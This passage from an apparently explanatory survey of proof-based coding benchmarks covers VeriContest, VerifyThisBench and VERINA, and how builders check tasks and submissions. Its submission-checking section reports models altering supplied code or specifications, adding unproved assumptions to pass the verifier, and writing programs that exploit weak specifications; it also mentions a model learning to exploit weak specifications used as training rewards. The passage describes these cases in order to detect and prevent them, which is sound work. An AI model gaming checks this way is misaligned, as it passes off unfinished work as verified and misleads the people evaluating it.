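Vempaty and colleagues cite end-to-end rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. These rates probably come from the earlier version, because in the revised results by difficulty GPT-5.5 solves about 51 of 722 LeetCode problems, or 7.1%. Anyone citing a VeriContest score should name the version. Vempaty and colleagues report 7.79% for their own system, VCG, but warn that this rate is not directly comparable because VCG uses a different budget and repair procedure.

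A combined pass rate can hide which step a model failed. One VeriContest problem, LeetCode 34, asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search, but its only postcondition was that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, so only the separate specification check caught the problem. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, but Verus could not prove two of its assertions.

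*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) contains 154 tasks from an annual verification competition. Models had to write everything, including the specification, from a description, using seven verification tools. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.62% of tasks on the first attempt and 9.37% within five. A pass requires only that the verifier accept the answer, so a correct proof of a nearly empty specification counts. The models also judged whether their own answers matched the task, which is weak evidence that they did.

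A second version, VerifyThisBenchXS, supplies part of each solution. Of its 481 tasks, 195 require writing the implementation, 90 the proof and 196 the specification. This design could show which part is hardest, but the main results are grouped by tool.

The overall scores of the two versions are not comparable either, because VerifyThisBenchXS has no tasks for CBMC and Verus, the two tools with which o3-mini did best. The model's overall score falls to 6.44% on this version despite the extra help, but its score with Dafny alone rises from 9.74% to 31.08%.

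### Checking the tasks before the run

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark builder makes a hint-completion task and a specification-to-code task from each of 100 verified Dafny programs. One model then attempts each task five times.

| Invented result | Hint completion | Specification-to-code |
|---|---|---|
| Reference programs that verify | 96, then 100 after repair | 96, then 100 after repair |
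| Tasks that pass with nothing added | 25 | 0 |
| Specifications that accept a trivial body | 6, then 0 after repair | 6, then 0 after repair |
| Tasks with a submission that Dafny accepts | 85 | 70 |
| Tasks solved after all checks | 80 | 66 |
| Faults in 20 inspected successes | 0 | 3 |

The builder shows that each task has a solution by running every reference program with the same Dafny version and time limit that will be used to test the model. Four programs fail because the newer version needs an extra assertion, which the builder adds.

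Requiring a reference solution makes a benchmark easier, because it excludes problems that nobody could prove. *VeriContest* discarded 354 of the 1,360 problems it attempted (26%) because neither the coding agent nor a human expert could finish the proof within the time allowed. Almost half of those required a proof that a greedy or dynamic-programming method finds the best answer. A benchmark should report how many problems it excluded this way, and why.

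To measure the no-model baseline, the builder submits each task file unchanged. In hint completion, 25 files pass. In specification-to-code, Dafny accepts all 100 because of their placeholders, but the screening rejects them all. The baseline should therefore go through the complete evaluation, not just the verifier.

**3. Try trivial bodies against each specification.** The builder replaces each implementation with programs that return a constant or an empty value. For six specifications, one of these programs verifies. The builder adds the missing postconditions and repeats the first two steps for the six changed files. The baseline stays at 25 in this example. Hint completion could have kept the old specifications, but using the new ones for both formats keeps the results comparable.

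This step is necessary even with expert review. *VeriContest* corrected 132 of its 1,006 specifications (13.1%) and found 60 of the errors by running postconditions on incorrect outputs. The original specification for LeetCode 34 accepted -9 and -8 as array positions because it had the same kind of gap that lets `BinarySearch` return -2.

The step matters even more if the tasks also serve as training rewards, because a model can learn to exploit weak specifications, as one did in Tan's first experiments.

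### Checking the submissions

**4. The necessary checks depend on the format.** In hint completion, Dafny accepts submissions for 85 tasks. The model changed the supplied program in three of these and added an unproved assumption in two, which leaves 80 valid submissions. In specification-to-code, the slots prevent the model from changing the specification, but four of the 70 accepted submissions contain an unproved assumption, which leaves 66.

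Edits can be much more common than in this example. When *VeriContest* asked for proofs of supplied programs, changes to the code or specification accounted for 36% of GPT-5.5's failures. That is about 31% of all its answers, though some of those answers would have failed verification anyway. The benchmark uses the Verus option `--no-cheating` to reject escape hatches.

5\. The builder reads a random sample of 20 successful submissions from each format. The hint-completion sample has no faults, although at 95% confidence up to nine of the 80 hint-completion successes could still have one. Three of the 20 specification-to-code programs avoid the intended work. Two call a function that the postcondition uses, and the third relies on a gap in the specification that the trivial bodies did not reveal.

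If the sample is typical, about 56 of the 66 successful programs do the intended work. The 95% interval runs from 44 to 62, which is too wide to separate two similar models. With a benchmark this small, the builder could read all 66 programs instead of sampling.

**6. Report each model's own rate, with the conditions.** For the invented run, the report could read:

- **Conditions:** one named model at high reasoning effort, Dafny 4.11.0, 30 seconds per verification, and five attempts with error messages.
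- **Hint completion:** 80 of 100, including 48 on the first attempt. Since 25 tasks need no hints, the model solved at least 55 of the other 75 (73%).
- **Specification-to-code:** 66 of 100, including 35 on the first attempt. Three of 20 inspected successes avoided the intended work.

If a second model solves eight hint-completion tasks that this one missed, the model union is 88%. That figure belongs on a separate line.

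### Attempts, effort and sampling error

The number of attempts can change a result more than the choice of model, and the kind of attempt matters too. On a subset of 200 *VeriContest* problems, GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of the supplied programs with one attempt and 20.5% with ten independent attempts. With ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its previous proof and the error messages, it proved 48.5%. The phrase "ten attempts" alone could describe either of the last two results.

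*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, by the company that makes that verifier, tests a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the benchmark's Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May 2026, before the model's release, so it may have seen some of them.

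The main experiment in the same paper avoids that problem because it requires Lean proofs that did not exist before. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the benchmark's problems, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. They had tools, worked examples and up to 40 official checks per theorem, so this result should not be compared with the score of a model that gives one answer without tools.

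Reasoning effort also belongs in the report. In a test on ten of these theorems, GPT-6 Luna proved none at low or medium effort and eight at the two highest settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up on ten other, more expensive theorems at low effort, within about two minutes each, but proved all ten at the two highest settings. Testing only at low effort would have suggested that these models could not prove the theorems.

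Small differences between models may be due to the choice of problems. On *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 scores 13.82% for proofs, with a 95% interval of 11.7% to 16.0%. A McNemar test finds no clear difference between this score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 12.92% (p = 0.45). The interval does not include variation between runs of the same model, which a builder can measure only by repeating the run.

The benchmark has a 300-problem subset for cheaper tests, chosen to match the full set in source, difficulty and proof length. Across ten models and six tasks, scores on the subset differ from scores on the full set by at most 2.92 points. The subset is therefore accurate enough to follow a system's progress, but not to rank models with similar scores.

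### The case for proof-based benchmarks

All this work has to be worth more than simply running tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that it is, because tests check only some inputs. Suppose a program fails on a share ε of inputs and a test suite draws k inputs at random. The probability that the program passes every test is

P = (1 − ε)ᵏ

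A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. Real test suites include deliberately difficult cases, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, but unlike a proof, they leave most inputs unchecked.

Their example is the binary search in Java's standard library, which added two positions to find the middle of the range. For nearly a decade, nobody noticed that the sum could overflow in a very large array. `BinarySearch` finds the middle in the same way, which is safe with Dafny's unbounded integers, but a programmer who copied the verified algorithm into Java would get the same bug. A proof therefore protects real code only if the verifier's model of the language matches the language the code runs in. Amrollahi and colleagues list such mismatches among the things a reviewer must check.

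The main experiment measures how often models can prove their own code correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote programs for the 189 VERINA tasks. If a program passed the tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it wrong.

| Outcome on VERINA | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and proved correct | 29 (15.3%) | 35 (18.5%) |
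| Passed the tests and proved wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 (59.8%) | 101 (53.4%) |
| Failed the tests | 10 (5.3%) | 8 (4.2%) |
| Did not compile | 37 (19.6%) | 45 (23.8%) |

The experiment shows that these models could rarely prove their own programs correct. It provides no evidence that the tests accepted incorrect programs, since neither model found a counterexample. Amrollahi and colleagues also concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct.

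Better evidence that tests miss errors comes from six bugs in the Python projects behind SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. In each case, the faulty code passed the project's tests but violated a short Lean specification that the repaired code satisfied. However, Amrollahi and colleagues chose these six from about 20 attempts and wrote the specifications from existing bug reports.

The specifications are also narrow. One covers a filter that should accept only rearrangements of a list in which every element has moved. It doesn't require the filter to accept any of these rearrangements, so a filter that rejects everything satisfies it. This specification is enough to stop a known bug from returning, but in a specification-to-code task, a model could satisfy it without writing a useful filter.

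Amrollahi and colleagues also argue that proofs can still distinguish models once nearly all pass the tests. The results from October 2026 weaken this argument for small programs. In the ten-theorem test in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, seven of the nine models proved at least eight theorems at every effort setting. Proof-based benchmarks may therefore need larger programs, with several files or changing state, to keep distinguishing the best models. Amrollahi and colleagues name the infrastructure for verifying such code as the main open problem.

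They do not propose abandoning tests and accept that a proof cannot correct a wrong specification. Tests also cover requirements that specifications often omit, such as time limits, which most of Breen and colleagues' verified competition programs exceeded.
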